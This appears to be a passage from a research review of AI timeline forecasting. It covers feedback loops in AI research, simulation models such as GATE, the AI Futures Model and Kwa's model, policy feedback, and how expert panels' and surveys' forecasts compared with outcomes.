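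Epoch AI has argued that compute will probably be a bottleneck, because inputs elsewhere in the economy are often hard to substitute for one another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds to this argument. One reason for doubt is that the same formula also limits the gains from adding compute. If σ were 0.5, a lab with its current staff and unlimited chips could at most double its research. That is hard to believe when researchers in the field have found uses for vastly more compute per person than they had ten years ago, though the limit could still hold if experiments have to keep growing.

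σ could also change. Whitfill has suggested that progress might take off while labour can still replace compute, then fade once σ falls below 1. Data shortages could weaken the loop in a similar way, as an earlier section explained.

### Growth spurts and minimum delays

AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run now needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old compute, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold gain in the same process raises the total gain to only 1.98-fold, because almost all the remaining compute goes to the process that AI hasn't improved.

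Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. A program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its top speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results it can check easily, such as speeding up existing models, and less with designing new kinds of model. A forecaster who measured the loop during a spurt might find a total above 1 and wrongly assume it would stay there.

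Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out changes before they know what to do next. AI researchers face the same problem if an experiment depends on the result of the previous one, or if a million of them pursue the same idea.

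Better tools can raise this limit, for example by helping AI agents divide up a project. According to Trammell, the outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If they fall somewhat behind, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they fall far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate once, and growth then stays steady. Hardly anyone has studied which of these is likely.

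In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. The equations above treat feedback as continuous, so a total elasticity above 1 takes A to infinity on a particular date. Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, as it does in real AI systems, A can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

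Suppose AI takes over chip design. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each doubling halves the time the next one takes. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many happen within four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, only five happen by the end of year four, a 32-fold improvement. After that, speed grows at a constant 16-fold a year.

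Ord therefore expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time can't fall any further, and slow down when AI approaches some limit. A forecaster who extrapolated from good data on the first phase would wrongly predict explosive growth.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A model may get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI research needs from the broad ones that affect the economy. The core feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so algorithmic progress could accelerate with little effect on the economy.

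Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third, but each doubling raises broad capability by 6 percent in the first year, 3 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third. Broad capability then grows by about 6 percent every year. This could happen if AI learns quickly from tasks that a computer can grade, such as speeding up a program, but lacks good data for tasks such as managing a project.

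Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might broaden if, for example, a narrow system found an algorithm that could learn any task from a few examples. Until then, it would probably bring in less new revenue than a broad acceleration, so the economic loop would be weaker.

The choice of measure can also make progress look more general than it is. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

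### The case for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that feedback from better software may be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It identifies fixed compute and long training times as the main obstacles, but argues that there are plausible ways around both.

A companion piece, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), adds two loops that would relieve the shortage of chips. It defines r as the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles, a measure closely related to the return to research. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, and r values from different loops add up.

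| Loop | What AI improves | Estimate of r | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance with the loops above it included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, synthetic data and other software | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Factories that robots build and run | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

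Because the r values add, loops too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. If software had an r of 0.8 and chip technology 0.4, for example, their combined r would be 1.2. The loops could also all be weak for the same reason, such as greater intelligence helping little with research.

The estimates depend heavily on judgment. For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of about 5 and reduces it to 60 percent of that value because research also needs equipment. It then doubles the result to about 6, because better chips allow more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, but the argument that new chips would loosen a compute bottleneck doesn't depend on the exact value of r.

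Whether feedback loops speed up progress depends on the period being forecast, because new chip factories take years to build. A two-year forecast should therefore give most weight to the software loop, which Forethought considers the least certain to accelerate. Forethought's case for acceleration is much stronger for a twenty-year forecast.

### Policy is missing from the equations

Forethought's percentages leave out anything people might do to slow AI down, and it says the true chance of acceleration is lower. Cunningham and colleagues discuss policy only outside their model. In the example with algorithms and data, the rule that halved one number also came from outside the model, and nothing in the matrix explains why or when a government would adopt it.

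A modeller could let policy respond to the speed of progress within the model. This response would be a balancing loop, and a delay in it can cause cycles, as it did for Meadows's car dealer.

Suppose AI progress is 10 percentage points a year faster than governments will accept. The reinforcing loop increases this gap by 10 percent a year, while new rules reduce it each year by 60 percent of the gap legislators last measured. If progress becomes slower than governments want, their support speeds it up in the same proportion. The table shows the gap in percentage points, which is negative when progress is too slow.

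| Age of the measurement | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One year old | 10 | 6.1 | −3.5 | −2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Two years old | 10 | 12.1 | 1.4 | −10.6 | −10.4 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

When governments act on current measurements, the gap closes smoothly. If the measurements are a year old, governments restrict AI for too long and then support it for too long, but these swings die out. If the measurements are two years old, the swings continue at about the same size, even though the rules are just as strong.

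In the two-year case, a forecaster with data only from years 0 to 2 would see progress speeding up and might predict an explosion. Another with data only from years 4 to 6 would see it slowing and might conclude that AI research was running out of ideas.

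## How do simulation models handle the feedback?

The example at the end of the last section used one equation and a few invented numbers to produce cycles. Forecasters who simulate AI progress do the same kind of arithmetic with more equations. They don't know the right numbers either, so they run the calculation thousands of times with different ones and count how often each date comes up.

### From assumptions to dates

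A simulation moves forward in small steps. At each step the program updates every stock by a rule, which appears in *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) in roughly this form:

next stock = current stock + (inflows − outflows) × length of the step.

Feedback needs no extra machinery. If this month's algorithms determine how fast next month's research goes, the program already contains a loop.

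Suppose a capability requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The capability then arrives in four years. Now suppose the forecaster is unsure of both numbers, and thinks the requirement could be 100, 10,000 or 1 million times today's level and the growth 5-, 10- or 20-fold a year. The nine combinations give arrival times from 1.5 to 8.6 years, with a median of 4. Real models usually draw the numbers at random from continuous ranges, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The share of runs in which the capability arrives by 2030 becomes the forecast probability that it arrives by then. Adding more runs won't reveal whether the forecaster's ranges were too narrow.

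A sensitivity test changes one number and holds the others at their middle values. Here, changing the requirement gives arrival times from 2 to 6 years, while changing the growth rate gives 3.1 to 5.7 years. Better evidence about the requirement would narrow the forecast more than better evidence about the growth rate.

A reinforcing loop changes both the dates and their spread. In this table, effective compute initially grows tenfold a year, and each tenfold gain increases the growth rate by a quarter of its original value.

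| Effective compute needed, relative to today | Arrival without feedback | Arrival with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 4 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 million times | 6 years | 3.7 years |

The loop takes less than five months off the shortest case and more than two years off the longest, because a longer path gives it more time to build up. All nine combinations then fall within a narrower range, from 1.2 to 5.2 years. A forecaster who leaves out a real reinforcing loop will therefore greatly overestimate the chance of late dates.

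### Three models built around compute

In her Biological Anchors report (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady exponential rates and that developers would spend more on their largest training runs. According to the AI Futures Project, her median was 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The model has no feedback loop, because AI in the model never speeds up research or brings in money. A breakthrough in 2030 would therefore not make the algorithms of 2031 any better than the model already assumed.

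Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) starts from similar training requirements, but makes progress in algorithms and chips depend on research spending, which rises faster as AGI approaches. AI also does some of the research in the model. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20 percent of them. In his simulations, automation shortened the time between those two levels of capability by a factor of about 2.5.

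With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute has since grown, and algorithms have improved, faster than he expected. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the inputs brings the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Better data on quantities people can at least partly observe therefore moved the forecast by around ten years.

Epoch AI's *GATE* goes further and includes the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and people reinvest part of the output in AI. Expanding too quickly costs extra because chip factories take time to build. With its median settings, the model predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

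In GATE, an imaginary "social planner" chooses all saving and investment to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how the future will go. Real investors have to guess whether the next model will pay for itself, and some invest mainly because their rivals do. Epoch AI offers an option in which investors start out uncertain about AI's potential and learn as they go, and it expects this uncertainty to reduce investment.

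GATE leaves out the availability and quality of data, so it can't show what happens if a court restricts training text. It also can't represent scale-dependent progress.

The loop can run through one AI company's revenue instead of the whole economy. That version is probably more useful for a forecast of the next few years, but the newer models leave it out.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. It has three stages, which all use the same formulas, unlike the stages in a simple timeline. The milestones between them only mark where new effects become important.

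The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's trend in time horizons (how long a task AI can complete), adjusting for changes in compute, staff and AI's help with research. The second stage ends when AI also matches the best human at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third stage, AI systems that do research improve their successors.

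The core feedback loop from the previous section runs through all three stages. With Lifland's settings, better research taste alone was enough to make each doubling of AI's research speedup come faster than the last in 38 percent of runs. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved, so a fast takeoff would also need more compute or better coding.

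The AI Futures Project also explains why its new model forecasts slower progress than the old one. At Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that delay arose because AI speeds up research less before that milestone in the new model. Revised estimates (mostly of how time horizons grow), slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute that experiments require added about a year each. Most of the change in the forecasters' views came from rebuilding the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

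One of the repairs shows how much a feedback loop depends on the form of an equation. The old model assumed that doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, and AI suddenly doubles the effort. Under the old assumption, algorithms would be three years ahead of schedule after three years. If ideas get harder to find at the rate those two growth rates imply, algorithms would be only about seven months ahead, and the lead would hardly grow after that.

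### One parameter and twenty-one years

Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he reports that changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before.

A small change in this parameter has a large effect because it compounds. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings to reach a milestone, and the first takes six months. If they all take six months, the milestone is five years away. If each takes 10 percent less time than the last, it is 3.3 years away, and if each takes 10 percent more, it is 8 years away. Yet after three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are less than four months apart, a difference that would be hard to detect with a few noisy measurements.

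Kokotajlo tried a less extreme change, making all doublings equally hard instead of using his preferred trend, in which they get easier. This delayed his date by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent models, the date became 2030. Both doubling times are defensible readings of the same graph, but they gave dates four years apart with his other settings unchanged.

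The model has no parameter for data and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably make the forecast dates for the milestones a little later. He moved his own median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for that reason but mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. The adjustment is sensible, but it means the published forecast isn't purely the simulation's output.

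### A year of revisions

The forecasts moved several times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

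In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder, which relied less on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2-fold, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20-fold. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

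log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028.

The starting value is hard to estimate. Starting with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a gain of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, though METR thought its result was too low. Starting with 1.04 would delay the date to about the spring of 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates in August, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. The agreement would be more persuasive if different people had set the parameters for each method.

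In the same update, the forecasters settled on an assumption about policy. They had previously implied that their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of them had assumed there would be none. Since August, they have forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project also began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of limits on compute.

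A bigger surprise came in the autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of the model.

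In response, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold figure. The median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could do all of a company's AI research without people, became February 2027. When they also required the histories to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the forecast progress was slower. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

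Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the result comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the unfiltered model is wrong about how AI reached a 1.7-fold speedup, it may also be wrong about what happens next. The result also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, at the bottom of METR's range, the case for such a large revision is much weaker.

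The November evidence also complicates the December 2025 revisions. The revisions had reduced AI's estimated effect on research, yet Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. Other measures had lagged behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress had been at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. The correction for ideas getting harder to find was still sound. The more likely lesson is that correcting one equation can make a model less accurate overall if its error had been offsetting another.

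### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his simpler model in February 2026 to see which parts of the AI Futures Model mattered. Written in the notation of the previous section, its main equation is

Ȧ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β).

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so if f rises from one third to two thirds, each remaining task gets twice as many people. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, this raises research output by only about 15 percent. Automation has a much larger effect as f approaches 1, because all the researchers then work on the few remaining tasks.

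As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve, which completes the reinforcing loop. Kwa's range for the curve's steepness implies that going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If growth stayed at his starting rates of 5-fold a year for algorithms and 2.6-fold for compute, going from 50 to 99 percent would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

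The median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. In METR's sensitivity test, the date depended most on the steepness of the curve and on β, which sets how fast ideas get harder to find. Even a β of 0.9 delayed the date only to 2034. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from about 15 hours of work and what he calls educated guesses. He made several assumptions that delay automation, for example that it never reaches 100 percent. But compute and the number of researchers follow paths he chose in advance, so a disappointing AI model can't lead investors to cut funding in his simulation. He would have liked to test the simulation on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI did so little of the research before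 2025.

### What if compute slows down?

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model both take future compute as given. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens if compute growth slows. It assumes that time horizon depends on effective compute and that improving algorithms requires compute for experiments. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. This is the same relation as in the previous section, with experimental compute in place of total research effort.

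If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, time horizons that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves three years from now, a milestone four years away is delayed by one year, but one ten years away is delayed by seven.

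To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. After they accounted for differences between families and benchmarks, a single relation between compute and time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation. The relation flattened somewhat at the top, and allowing for that made the delays longer. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families.

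The larger limitation is that Whitfill and colleagues deliberately make compute the only constraint on research, which rules out an acceleration from AI labour. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the result would no longer hold if the AI workforce grew much faster than compute and labour could replace experiments. The estimates in the previous section don't settle whether it can.

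### What the models include

| Model | Data | Algorithms | Compute | Investment | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | Absent as a separate input | Exogenous | Exogenous | Exogenous | Absent |
| Davidson's model (2023) | Absent as a separate input | Endogenous | Endogenous | Partly endogenous: assumed growth, faster near AGI | Absent |
| GATE (2025) | Absent | Endogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous | Exogenous, if a user adds it |
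| AI Futures Model (2025, with revisions) | Tied to algorithms | Endogenous | Exogenous | Exogenous, as part of the compute path | Exogenous since 2026; earlier forecasts unclear |
| Kwa's model (2026) | Absent | Endogenous | Exogenous | Absent as a separate input | Absent |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Absent | Endogenous | Exogenous | Exogenous, from OpenAI's projection | Absent |

All the models since 2023 let algorithms respond to something else in the model, but none does this for policy. In December 2026, Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate how far waiting periods would delay AI, but he had to set the rules' start date and strictness himself.

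### Letting governments and companies react

A system dynamics model could make policy endogenous by adding a stock such as the strictness of regulation, which rises when AI progress alarms legislators. For example, the nine cases with feedback from the start of this section could include a government that halves the speed of progress one year after AI has covered half the distance. In the fastest case, AI would arrive before the rules took effect. The rules would add about two months to the middle case and about a year to the slowest, widening the range from 1.2–5.2 years to 1.2–6.3. Adding the same six-month delay to every run would instead shift the whole range without widening it.

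System dynamics usually treats a group such as "governments" as one quantity. An agent-based model simulates each member separately, with its own decision rule. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) contains a design for an agent-based simulation of AI regulation in which different kinds of organisations adapt to new rules. The aim is to find side effects, such as firms moving to places with lighter rules or complying only on paper.

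Researchers have used this approach to study AI races. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who either take safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them is faster but risks a disaster. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions, suppose two developers race for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. If only one skips the precautions, it is certain to win the race but has a 40 percent chance of losing everything in a disaster, so it can expect 60. A fine of 20 reduces that to 40, which is less than the 50 it could expect by being careful.

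*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that unconditional sanctions, such as an automatic fine, can reduce social welfare in some short races because they suppress beneficial innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) reports from its simulations that the need for regulation depends on who competes with whom, and that measures aimed at a few influential developers might change everyone's behaviour.

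These models explain why a rule might work, but they don't predict when AI milestones will happen. The 2019 paper used a model because there wasn't enough data about AI races. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, developers and regulators, still left real-world tests to future research. It also left out companies that relocate to escape regulation and didn't fully capture the race between companies.

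*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how the diffusion of technologies interacts with the allocation of investment. The interaction produces booms and busts, particularly when diffusion or investment is high. These swings can be chaotic for a while, so tiny initial differences lead to very different paths. If AI investment behaves like this, more runs and better data would help a forecaster estimate how often busts occur, but not when the next one will come. A smooth compute path, such as the one in Kwa's model, contains no busts.

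*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) provides the best test so far, and it concerns policy itself. It introduced PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Language models received only evidence from before each decision and had to predict whether the policy would pass, whom it would affect and whether those affected would gain or lose. Models trained for the task, or given all the evidence together, forecast better than a more lifelike simulation that divided the work among several agents. PolicyCast doesn't test whether a simulation can predict how a policy changes AI progress, which is the link the forecasting models are missing.

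*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends simulations for governance because they can reveal unintended consequences and adaptive responses, and says their value isn't in prediction. This fairly describes what system dynamics and agent-based models currently offer AI forecasters.

### Is more realism worth the guesswork?

Adding a missing feedback loop makes a model more realistic, but somebody has to guess how strong the loop is. Suppose a loop brings a milestone forward by two years. A forecaster who leaves it out will predict a date two years too late. If she includes it but her guess about its effect is typically off by three years, her single best date will usually be less accurate than if she had left it out. If her guess is typically off by only one year, her date will be more accurate.

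A forecaster who omits a feedback loop also omits the uncertainty about it, so her range of dates will be too narrow. A good compromise is to publish a simple model's central date along with the results of adding each doubtful loop at a weak and a strong setting. Readers can then see which guess produces which part of the range.

Several models have medians in the early 2030s, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. Kwa derived his model from the AI Futures Model, and GATE and Davidson's model both took their approach to training requirements from Biological Anchors. If effective compute turns out to be a poor guide to what AI can do, most of these forecasts will be wrong together.

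Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to challenge the assumptions of influential AI models, publish sensitivity tests and compare predictions with outcomes, as scientists do for climate models. The AI Futures Project's miss in November was useful because the project had published a probability that others could check. The forecast also tested the strength of the feedback loop, years sooner than a forecast of a distant date could.

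Simulations may be more reliable for comparing two policies than for predicting a date. If a simulation puts a milestone two years too late both with and without a new rule, the difference between the two runs could still be right. But this holds only if the source of the error doesn't also affect the estimate of what the rule does. The effect of a waiting period, for example, depends on how much each new AI model speeds up research, which the AI Futures Model had underestimated.

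## Can experts and prediction markets forecast a system that reacts to events?

None of the simulations in the previous section let governments react to AI progress. People can allow for such reactions without writing an equation. An expert who has watched towns vote against data centres, and remembers how quickly the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, can consider both when forecasting a date.

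In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters expected this early because Anthropic had held back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had become dangerous. Others expected it late because they thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. Both groups were reasoning about feedback between AI and policy, but the 50 percent figure doesn't show their reasoning.

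Forecasts that give only a date are hard to update when policy changes. Suppose two experts both expect AGI in 2035. One thinks new rules will delay it by four years, from 2031. The other expects 2035 whatever governments do. If Congress then rejects every AI bill, the first expert should move to 2031 and the second shouldn't move. A reader who has only the panel's median of 2035 can't work out the new forecast.

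### A panel that answers every month

The survey about restrictions was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which every month questions experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel began with 339 experts, and disagreement between people accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Panellists also wrote 1.7 million words of explanation.

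These explanations reveal some of the reasoning behind the forecasts. In the fourth wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for most questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found deep disagreements in their reasoning. Some panellists attributed high company valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. A disappointing year for AI sales should affect these two camps very differently. But nobody can change one assumption in the 1.7 million words of explanation and rerun the forecasts, as they could with a simulation.

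Asking the same question again at least shows how much events have changed people's views. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The same wave included a question about AGI, which the organisers defined as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median forecast for when that would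 happen, if it does, is 2050.

The "if" matters. For an overall chance of 50 percent, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional chance was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives an overall median of about 2057. (Medians don't combine exactly, so this is only a rough figure.)

### How wording changes the answer

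Katja Grace and colleagues run the best-known survey of AI researchers through the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They pooled 1,714 answers and got a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

They also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation. The median answer was 2116, or 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so on a literal reading machines that could do every task could do every job, and the gap shouldn't exist. Sarma and colleagues think the question about labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents read it that way, deployment could explain part of the gap.

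The format of a question also affects the answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Analysts must then judge how to turn each person's answers into a probability curve and how to pool the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three experts are certain of 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of 2040, while averaging their dates gives 2057.

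Respondents to the 2023 survey had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A major war would clearly count as a disruption, and a ban on AI research might. The 2047 forecast was therefore conditional, and respondents who expected governments to stop AI research may have left that expectation out of their answers.

LEAP has a different problem, because some of its questions are about what its own panel will say. In its first report, the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. That figure is a share of panellists, not the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 percent would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

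### METR's pilot

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a survey about the feedback loop in AI research. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. METR defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a million-fold in total. For the same growth to happen in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. Someone who took "threefold" to mean that annual growth rises from tenfold to 30-fold would forecast a much smaller acceleration.

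The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median more than doubled to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only to 20.5 percent, perhaps because the experts already expected AI systems to do this.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap.

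The two groups' explanations suggest why they disagreed. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The superforecasters also expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extremes. Human intervention would be a balancing loop, so part of the disagreement was about how people would react to AI.

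METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The question stays open until the end of 2028. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes 8 percent look low, but the estimate covers only one company and has a wide range.

### Which way did the forecasts err?

Other forecasts can already be compared with results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the 2025 predictions of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who had answered an AI Digest survey. They were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts for 2026, including his own, with the results so far.

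| What people forecast | Who | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), 2025 | AI Digest survey (421 people) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), 2025 | Same | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), 2025 | Same | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (computer use), 2025 | Same | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
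| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | Same | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | Same | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 33% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 | Too slow |
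| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |

Most errors about capability were in the same direction. The programming score of 33 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it represents 5 problems out of 15. Todd gives the score as 53 percent, but the experts were about five years behind by either figure.

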